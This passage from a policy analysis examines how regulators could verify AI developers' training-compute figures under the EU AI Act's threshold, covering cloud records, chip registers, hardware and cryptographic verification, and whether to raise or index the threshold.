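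The power data were simulated, and no one has yet repeated the test at a real data centre with thousands of chips. Some harmless work, such as processing documents in bulk with a finished model, may produce a rhythm in power use similar to that of training. More importantly for a compute threshold, the rhythm is the same for a run of 10^24 operations as for one of 10^25. Such a meter is therefore better suited to finding undeclared training than to correcting a declared total.

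### Finding a run that nobody declared

Regulators could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. They would establish who owns each customer and what it wants the chips for. Erben and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could consult this information when it suspects that a company is offering an undeclared model in the EU. The American proposal of January 2024 would have introduced similar checks, but only for foreign customers.

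Identifying customers also makes it easier to trace a training run split between accounts or cloud companies, as long as someone can combine the records. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Few customers rent on this scale, so the checks could be thorough. A determined customer can still use a front company, and the checks would not cover a developer that trains in its own data centre.

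A register of clusters would cover those developers too. Erben and colleagues propose building one from public announcements, mandatory disclosures by owners and sales reports from chip companies, possibly supplemented by satellite images. Meta, for example, has announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. The register would give the AI Office a list of companies to question, though owning a large cluster does not show what a company has trained.

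It is hard to decide how small a cluster a register should include. Order 14110's reporting rule covered only clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more. But about 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do it in less than five months. A European register would therefore have to start at a few thousand chips and would include many clusters that never train a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than look for data centres, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. Secret sites may be hard to find, and improving methods of distributed training will let many sites train a model together.

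The AI Office could also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, since scaling laws relate compute to performance. This requires no confidential data and works for any released model, declared or not. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

This test could easily flag an honest company. It would have flagged DeepSeek-V3, whose published figures are consistent. The model's developer reported performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet pre-training took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the older GPT-4. An outlier is a good reason to ask a company for its records, but not to accuse it of wrongdoing, because better training methods and distillation can both produce such a result.

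### Can the AI Office get the cloud records?

Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to get data from cloud companies or make them identify their customers. The act's information requests go only to model providers, so a company that only rents out chips could probably refuse one.

New EU legislation could close this gap only partly. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its rules abroad or rely on other governments, especially the United States. But American law has no ready mechanism for this. Heim, Fist and colleagues note that the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information for industry assessments, but does not establish continuous reporting or a clear way to check compliance.

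A voluntary arrangement would be quicker. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging model providers to request their own usage data from cloud companies and submit it as proof of compliance. An honest provider just below the threshold would have good reason to do this, since it might avoid a long exchange with the AI Office, but a dishonest one could refuse or submit data from only one of its cloud companies.

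The AI Office could make the second trick riskier by combining the voluntary statements with a formal information request. It could ask the provider to list every cloud company and data centre it used and to attach a usage statement from each. The provider could then be fined if it left one out and the omission was discovered. The office's power to require the statements is less certain than its power to require the list, because the provider doesn't yet have the statements.

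### The confidentiality objection

Cloud companies may resist because they have promised their customers privacy. Even without code or data, a record of chip use can reveal when a developer is training its next model and roughly how large it will be. Customers might move to countries with less oversight. They might also worry about how governments would use the information, since states already use legal powers to obtain data from technology companies for intelligence purposes.

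Heim, Fist and colleagues reply that cloud companies already collect most of the necessary data and share some of it with third parties, such as to prevent fraud or comply with government requests. Checking compute requires information about how customers use the chips, but not about what they are computing. The scheme would apply only to the few customers capable of training a frontier model. Cloud companies could keep the records to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If the customer was in an allied country, the cloud company could report to that country's government instead of the US government.

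The European Commission has committed to protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information that it obtains while enforcing the act. That answers part of the objection, but a cloud company could still breach its contract by handing over records voluntarily. A legal duty to share them or the customer's consent would remove that problem.

To check a declaration of 9 × 10^24 operations, the AI Office could start with the customer's total chip-hours and the type of chip. If the total is too small for a run above the threshold, the office needs no further records. Otherwise, it needs to know how much of the total was used for training, and the more detailed records that could show this also reveal the most about the developer's work.

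## Could chips and cryptography prove how much compute was used?

Chips and cryptography could eventually prove that a developer stayed below a compute threshold without revealing how it built its model, but nobody has built a complete system for this. Simpler methods work today, such as inspecting data centres, keeping records that no one can alter later, and rerunning samples of the training. These are probably good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but two rival states would need much stronger verification.

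### A balance sheet for chips

Compute accounting works like a balance sheet. On one side is the computation that a data centre's chips performed, and on the other is the work that the developer declares. Scher and Thiergart describe three steps:

1. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did.
2. A verifier, such as a regulator's inspector, checks that the register is correct.
3. The data centre shows that too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared large training run.

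Take a site where 100,000 H100s work for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Their total is:

100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the developer divides this total as follows (the figures are invented):

| Use | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training a declared model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 39% |
| Answering customers' questions | 1.4 × 10^26 | 45% |
| Research experiments | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10% |
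| Unexplained | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6% |

The unexplained compute is too small to include a 10^26 FLOP run, but it could include two 10^25 FLOP runs. This holds only if the verifier has checked the other three entries. If nobody has checked the research experiments, up to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP could have gone into an undeclared model.

The verifier must account for about 68% of the total to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 at this site, and about 97% to rule out one of 10^25. Lower thresholds are therefore harder to verify, which makes the EU's task harder than California's or New York's. The required share also rises with the number of chips. If a developer has a million H100s, the verifier must account for 99.7% of the total to rule out a hidden run of 10^25.

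Measuring the total that precisely is hard. At peak speed, the 100,000 chips would perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so 10^25 FLOP is only 1.3 percentage points of utilisation. If the verifier believes the chips averaged 40% when they averaged 41.3%, it has missed a whole training run at the EU threshold. Even Meta's unusually detailed figures for Llama 3.1 405B leave its utilisation uncertain by several points.

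### Three ways to do the sums

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. In the simplest, the verifier counts chip-hours, for instance with an electricity meter on each server, and converts the declared work into chip-hours too:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

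The verifier deliberately assumes a high utilisation. If the assumed figure were too low, a developer that worked faster than expected would have spare chip-hours it could use undetected. But a high figure can make an honest developer that works more slowly appear to have unexplained chip-hours. Suppose the site spent all 90 days on declared training at 40% utilisation, and the verifier assumes 45%. The declared work then accounts for only 89% of the chip-hours, and the chips could have performed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the other 11%. The honest developer would pass a test for hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP but fail one for 10^25 FLOP.

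The verifier can instead estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power draw, but the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the type of work, the number format, the clock speed and the temperature. Power draw also includes repeated work, such as recomputed activations, which the verifier cannot easily distinguish from a hidden run. The verifier could forbid recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect that to make training substantially less efficient.

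The remaining option is to compare each chip's physical signature, such as its power draw over time, with the signature the declared work should produce. Chip-hours that don't match count as unexplained.

Baker and colleagues think that measurements from outside the chips suit cases where a small undeclared fraction of compute is not a major concern. This condition fits a threshold of 10^26 operations better than one of 10^25.

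Even a verifier who knew the exact total would still have to decide which operations legally count towards which model. The Commission's rules include compute used to generate private synthetic data and exclude compute used for failed experiments. Two honest verifiers could agree on every entry in the table above and still disagree about whether the declared model had exceeded a compute threshold.

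### Snapshots of the weights

Each entry in the balance sheet needs evidence behind it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for chips to keep that evidence themselves:

1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, interrupts each chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. The developer keeps the copy, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
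3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer provides a training transcript, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and intermediate versions of the weights.
5. The verifier repeats parts of the transcript in a facility that both sides trust, to confirm that this training would have produced the weights found on the chip.

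A model's data and settings almost completely determine its weights. The scheme relies on this, because it should make it hard to invent a different training history that leads to the same weights. A confirmed transcript also gives the number of training tokens, which can't be read from the finished model. That number and the parameter count are enough to calculate the training compute of an ordinary dense model.

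Inspectors need to find only one chip from each large run. Shavit calculates how many they have to check:

s ≥ (M ÷ T) × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of M days.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the size of the run, in FLOP.
- T is the length of the run, in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
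- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- f is the number of snapshots each chip saves per day.

The term H ÷ (a × T × C) is the smallest share of the developer's chips that could have completed the run in time. The next term is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot during the period. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95%.

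For a developer with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP requires 771 inspections a year. The same chance requires only 60 inspections for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but about 24,000 for one the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP). The number of inspections is almost inversely proportional to the size of the run.

With these figures, the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice H, because the first H operations can't show that the developer went any further. To catch a model just above 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to set H at half that and inspect about 1,500 chips a year.

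Shavit estimated that monitoring training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

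The scheme needs chips that run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and many older chips lack the necessary security features. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, are also a problem because there is no simple way for the firmware to recognise AI training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, and the verifier would learn nothing about them.

### Repeating part of the work

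A verifier can repeat samples of the training even if the chips save no snapshots. In a technique called proof-of-learning, the developer stores checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from successive stages of training. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one. The two have to match only approximately, because small hardware variations lead to different weights even when the same training is repeated faithfully.

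The number of checks can be small. If a fraction q of the declared work is false, k random checks find at least one false piece with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. At the site in the example, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 3.2% of the total. If the developer had covered it with false entries for the same amount of compute, about 90 checks would find at least one of them with 95% probability. For a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, eight checks would be enough.

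Verification also takes little computation. If a developer stored 10,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^25 FLOP and the verifier repeated 90 of the segments between them, the repeats would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $170,000 of chip rental at October 2026 prices. Storage may be the bigger burden, because one checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

Repeating a segment shows that the recorded computation leads to the recorded result. The verifier must also rule out that the developer composed the record without doing the work. Baker and colleagues list further tests for this:

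- The starting weights came from a random process that the verifier can reproduce.
- The order of the training data was random.
- Each checkpoint shows stronger memory of the data the model saw most recently.
- The model improved at the rate that scaling laws predict.

Researchers have defeated some of the published proof schemes, and none yet has a mathematical guarantee of security. The tests are weakest for reinforcement learning, because nobody can set in advance the order of data that the model generates during training. Developers rely on reinforcement learning much more now than when Shavit wrote, so this weakness now matters more.

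A related family of methods, proof-of-training-data, tests whether a developer trained on exactly the data it declared. For a compute threshold, the number of tokens matters most. A working proof of training data would catch a developer that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor, which comparing the two compute estimates cannot do. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers had done only limited testing of these methods by 2025.

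These checks have to run somewhere both sides trust. The developer will not hand over its weights and data, and the verifier will not trust a result from a computer that the developer controls. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster in a guarded building. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, and the developer would control everything that leaves the building, so that only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" gets out.

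A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. Shavit judged such methods too inefficient for large training runs, and Ansari found no practical system at that scale in April 2026. For now, cryptography has a narrower use. A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the hash was made, and a digital signature can identify the device that made the record, but neither shows that the record was true in the first place.

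### Counters on the chip

The most direct approach is for each chip to count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions and data traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point and the weakest protection against a dishonest owner.

New chips could track computation better. One design that Ansari reviews spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which tracks an allowance of computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

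Each counter measures the work of one chip, but the law applies to a model, so someone would still have to add up the readings from thousands of chips and assign them to the right training run. The counters would also include recomputation and other work that the Commission excludes from its count of training compute.

Confidential computing is a set of chip security features that shield a program and its data even from the machine's owner. A chip with these features can sign a certificate that it ran a particular program on particular data. The UK's AI Security Institute used this approach for confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit. Ansari considers confidential computing better suited to limited tasks on one chip than to certifying a whole frontier training run.

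Baker and colleagues expect on-chip methods to eventually have the smallest margins of error, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A second processor beside the chip

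Designers can put the checks in a separate device to avoid relying on the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a combination it calls a FlexHEG. All data and instructions to and from the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which keeps signed records of the work and can exchange them with other chips' guarantee processors.

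Together, the processors could certify that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations without disclosing the exact total. This is close to ideal evidence for enforcing a compute threshold, because the regulator would learn whether the model exceeded the threshold and very little else.

The design would be open source, so each side could look for hidden functions. Both would still have to trust the factories that made the processors and enclosures. A FlexHEG could also block forbidden work or disable the chip, but a regulator that only wants to check a figure does not need those powers. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that for verification, it is enough if tampering leaves visible traces.

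Nobody knows how much the extra processor would slow the chips down. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances and 5% if regulation required the device.

### Sensors and network taps

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. One layer uses security features in the chips, and two use devices outside them (network taps and physical sensors). The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

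A network tap reads the data passing through a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every connection between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later select some hashes and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where it would be checked against the work the developer declared. An optical splitter on the verifier's line would let the developer confirm that only hashes were leaving, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

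These taps are meant to stop a developer from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building unnoticed. They would not measure compute, but they would give the verifier data for its other checks.

Physical sensors come closer to monitoring the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson's software learned the current patterns of permitted work, in this case idling and answering questions, and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

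The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At the same false alarm rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on a complete and clean recording of the permitted work. It detects training but doesn't measure how much compute the training used. It can therefore help show that chips declared as serving customers were doing so, but it cannot correct the compute total for a declared training run.

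The table compares the technical methods by what they could establish if they worked as intended.

| Method | What it could prove | What the verifier learns | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and inspections | Which training run a sampled chip took part in | Hashes and chip numbers | The signed firmware and the checking facility |
| Repeating samples of the work | That the declared work produces the declared results | Pass or fail | The checking facility |
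| Proof of training data | That the developer used the declared data and no more | Pass or fail | The checking facility and the statistical tests |
| On-chip counters | How many operations each chip performed | Totals for each chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| FlexHEG | Whether a model's total is below a limit | Yes or no | The makers of the processor and enclosure |
| Network taps | Whether outside traffic fits the declared work | Hashes, plus pass or fail on samples | The physical monitoring of the site |
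| Current or power sensors | Whether chips did anything unlike the declared work | Electrical readings | The sensors and the reference recording |

### How much of this exists

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale in April 2026. Some appear at two levels because a simple version is ready and a secure one is not. The ones most relevant to checking a compute figure are these:

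| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud records, physical inspections, coarse power monitoring, workload classification with cooperative operators |
| Near-term | Chip registers, identification of cloud customers, certificates from existing commercial security features |
| Requires research and development | On-chip operation counters, proofs of training, FlexHEG, secure certification of whole workloads |
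| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

The third row contains all the methods that would give the strongest proof of total compute. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to be in enough chips. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, such chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

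Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range with a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add FlexHEG hardware to the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This estimate is too optimistic for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because old chips can still reach that threshold long after they stop being competitive at the frontier. A few thousand H100s can do it within months, and they will still be able to in 2034 if they are in working order.

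Devices added to existing chips would arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which already handles a server's traffic, with one that contains a guarantee processor. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. But when Ansari reviewed the field, no one had manufactured a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attack.

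Progress in 2026 was most visible in sensors. Besides the work on the H200, Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp also measured a chip's current. Their software recognised training with 97% accuracy on model families that were new to it. All of these were laboratory tests on single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues only simulated the power draw of a whole data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have so far published a design, and they expect a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

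### Cooperative companies

A domestic regulator does not need most of this technology, because it can demand records, punish false answers and send inspectors, and the companies it supervises are unlikely to sabotage their own chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Petrie and Aarne, who want FlexHEGs mainly for international agreements, accept that in domestic regulation a trusted intermediary such as a cloud company could check how customers use its chips. Ansari concludes that regimes like the EU's can work with existing mechanisms.

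The most useful addition would be a training transcript that the developer commits to during the run. Shavit recommended in 2023 that responsible companies store transcripts of their large runs and publish the hashes. Suppose a provider expects to use a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and deposits a hash of its logs and checkpoints every week. If the AI Office later doubts the figure, the provider must produce records that match the hashes. It can't alter the records once a dispute begins, so to deceive the office it would have had to falsify them from the beginning.

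Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the segments. If the company cooperates, they might do this on its own cluster, which is less secure than using a separate building but avoids having to build one. This would confirm the number of parameters and tokens, which would resolve most of the uncertainty about whether a run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Measurements of power or chip-hours are too imprecise to distinguish between those two figures.

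For rented chips, the inspectors could compare the result with a total from the cloud provider's records, using the kind of audit that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) outlines.

Compute accounting is also easiest for smaller companies near the threshold, which have the strongest reason to understate their totals. A company with 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator has to account for only 35% of that capacity, which it could do with ordinary job logs and a few spot checks.

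The largest developers are much harder to check in this way, but checking matters less for models that are far above the threshold. The difficult case is a large developer that trains an extra model and keeps it for internal use. No current method can account for 99.7% of what a million chips did. A regulator would have to rely on staff to report such a model, which is a decent safeguard, given that Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors.

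### Rival states

Several of these shortcuts fail between governments that do not trust each other. Neither government would let the other's inspectors work on a cluster that held its best models. Each might suspect the other of tampering with its chips during design or manufacture, and a state that wanted to cheat could silence its employees. FlexHEGs, jointly secured checking facilities and network taps without a shared processor are meant for this situation. Building them only to enforce the EU act's reporting duties would be disproportionate.

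Even so, the plans for international agreements depend heavily on people. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found that seven included on-site inspectors, four included on-chip verification and three included rerunning declared work.

They also concluded that monitoring known data centres becomes more expensive as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, but remains possible because inspectors who cannot resolve a doubt can ultimately have the power switched off. Finding hidden data centres becomes unworkable first. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Records of chip sales help, but about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count could not be traced to a particular company.

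A hidden site with 5,000 H100s, half the size that satellites can reliably detect, would need about 58 days to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and more than a year and a half for 10^26.

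## Should the thresholds be raised, indexed or replaced?

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation. France, Germany, a technology lobby group and the Joint Research Centre study by outside experts have all called on it to raise the threshold, which still appears to be 10^25 as of December 2026.

Other proposals would raise the threshold automatically or replace it with a measure of a model's capabilities, its number of users or its developer's size. Each of these also requires someone to supply a figure, and only some of those figures are easier to check than training compute.

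### The Commission's power to change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power the law gives it. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could make a change necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same capability takes fewer operations. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because developers can afford larger runs. The article does not specify which should count for more.

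The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. Dropping compute altogether, or placing the duties on companies according to their size, would probably require amending the act itself.

The EU amended the act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 51 unchanged and restates the conditions on the Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and is extended automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. A delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in January 2027, it would normally apply from April at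 the earliest, or from July after an extension.

The Commission has been considering a change since at least spring 2025. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the law firm Pinsent Masons (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks, but did not say whether it should be raised or lowered.

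In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The act already has a rebuttal procedure, so they presumably wanted a more usable one. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question out of its wider effort to simplify digital law.

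The Commission left the threshold out of the simplification package it proposed in November 2025, and the trade association CCIA complained that it had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Member states' representatives on the AI Board also met that month. Their topics included literacy, test environments and industrial AI, but Uuk's summary of the meeting does not mention the threshold. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission's undated web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

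### How many models are above each line?

Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed 10^25 operations. Epoch AI maintains the best-known public list, but second-hand reports of its count conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website that publishes regulatory briefings, reported a count of 12 in April 2026. A few weeks later, the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, a figure it took from another outlet.

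The figure of 12 is hard to believe because the website describes the list as cumulative, and Epoch AI estimated that around 20 models were already above the threshold at the end of 2024. "More than 30" is plausible but second-hand. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the months after April, which would make the total larger by now.

There is no reliable count of training runs above 10^26 operations, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it likely that the largest runs had passed that threshold. Public counts for either threshold may be too high, given Kaplan's remark about outside estimates.

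Even an accurate public list would differ from the EU's own total. It may count several versions that the Commission treats as one model, and outsiders rarely know about the private synthetic data that the Commission includes. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would show how many it has classified but not how many providers have wrongly failed to notify it.

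### Why a fixed line catches more models each year

Suppose the largest training run takes 10^26 operations today, and the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The table shows how large a run must be, relative to the largest, to cross each threshold.

| Years from now | Largest run, in FLOP | 10^25 as a share of it | 10^26 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10% | 100% |
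| 1 | 4–5 × 10^26 | 2–2.5% | 20–25% |
| 2 | 1.6–2.5 × 10^27 | 0.4–0.6% | 4–6% |
| 3 | 6.4–12.5 × 10^27 | 0.08–0.16% | 0.8–1.6% |

At the start, a developer has to use a tenth of the leader's training compute to cross the 10^25 threshold. Two years later, about a two-hundredth is enough, which many more companies can manage. Models from earlier years also stay covered, because the act has no clear procedure for exempting a model that has fallen behind the frontier.

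If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, raising the threshold tenfold would postpone the problem for 17 to 20 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years, and ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years). By then, the threshold would be as far below the largest runs as it was before the change.

### Raising the line to 10^26

In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should spend its limited time on frontier models. They also cited society's adaptation to older models.

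Their worry about numbers came from their projections, which ranged from 25 to 2,007 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, so the upper figure would mean about 56 models per person. If the true number is in the tens, as the press reports suggest, there is about one model per person.

The staff shortage is also a weaker argument than it looks, because the act requires providers to do the testing and the AI Office can choose which models it examines. The 2026 amendments require that the office receive "adequate resources", although this remains subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

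Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would also free smaller developers from the extra duties, as France and Germany wanted. The EU would then use the same number as California and New York, although the three would still count compute differently. The higher threshold would also be easier to enforce, because a hidden run of 10^26 operations takes up more of a developer's chips than one of 10^25.

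But Erben and colleagues made their recommendation before Kaplan's disclosure. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission could designate them individually, and Erben and colleagues rely on this power to catch capable models below the threshold. Individual designation is reasonable for an occasional exception but poorly suited to most of a leading developer's products, because the extra duties would begin only once the Commission had designated each model.

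On present evidence, the case for raising the threshold to 10^26 is weak. A smaller increase, to perhaps 3 × 10^25, might drop some outdated models while still covering the leading ones, but the published figures don't show which models it would drop. The AI Office is better placed to find out because it receives each notified model's compute to two significant figures. It could list the models that any proposed threshold would drop and test a few of them before the change.

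### Lowering it as algorithms improve

DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is the obvious example for those who want a lower threshold, but a threshold low enough to cover it would also apply to many companies that are far from the frontier. To cover the model by compute alone, the EU would have had to lower the threshold to roughly 3 × 10^24. A thousand H100s can do that much training in 88 days at 40% utilisation, for less than $6 million at October 2026 rental prices.

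The threshold would also have to keep falling, by a factor of about six each year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and each reduction would bring in more older models. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might need to exempt models developed before a certain date. Developers would then have to report when a model's training began, and a company could gain by presenting a new model as a continuation of an old one. The compute figure would also be harder to check than it is now.

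For these reasons, Erben and colleagues treat a lower threshold as a last resort and would rather use other powers against capable small models. But they assumed that training runs were growing faster than algorithms were improving, and warned that the reverse would be a serious problem for compute thresholds. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, which is less than the sixfold annual improvement in algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimate. That estimate is too uncertain to show that algorithms are now improving faster, but the assumption no longer looks safe.

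Erben and colleagues describe a different, worse failure that could occur if developers stopped training larger base models and instead kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capability could then rise a great deal while total compute hardly changed. A lower threshold would cover many ordinary models and still fail to identify the best ones. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger source of progress, but it can also take a lot of compute, so total compute may still rise with capability.

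### Tying the line to the largest runs

The EU could set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, so that it wouldn't have to argue over a new number every few years. Erben and colleagues give the example of one tenth. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a later run of 2 × 10^27 would raise it to 2 × 10^26.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run's compute keeps the number of covered models manageable and still includes a leading model trained with somewhat less compute than the largest. But providers would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their obligations. The threshold also misses models that reach the frontier with even less than a tenth of that compute.

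The bigger difficulty is that developers seldom publish how much compute their largest models took, so the Commission would have to rely on their confidential notifications. Anyone could then multiply the published threshold by ten to learn the size of the largest training run, which may well be a trade secret.

With an index, one company's reported compute would also affect every other company's duties. Companies now have an obvious incentive to report too little. Under an index, a leader that reported 10^27 instead of 5 × 10^26 would double the threshold and could free its own smaller models from the extra duties. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. The AI Office would therefore have to check the largest runs for exaggeration, which current proposals for verifying compute are not mainly designed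 to detect.

Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend of frontier models as a sturdier basis for the threshold. No single company could move such an index much, and developers would know the threshold years ahead. The disadvantage is that the threshold could overtake the largest models if their growth slows. Suppose it starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises four- to fivefold a year, but the largest runs stop growing. After one year the threshold is at 40–50% of the largest run, and after two years it is above every model. Since Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, a trend formula would need a way to stop raising the threshold.

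It is also unclear whether the Commission could adopt a self-adjusting formula under Article 51(3). The Parliament and the Council can object to each delegated act, but such a formula would let later increases take effect without giving them another chance to object.

### Reviews every six months

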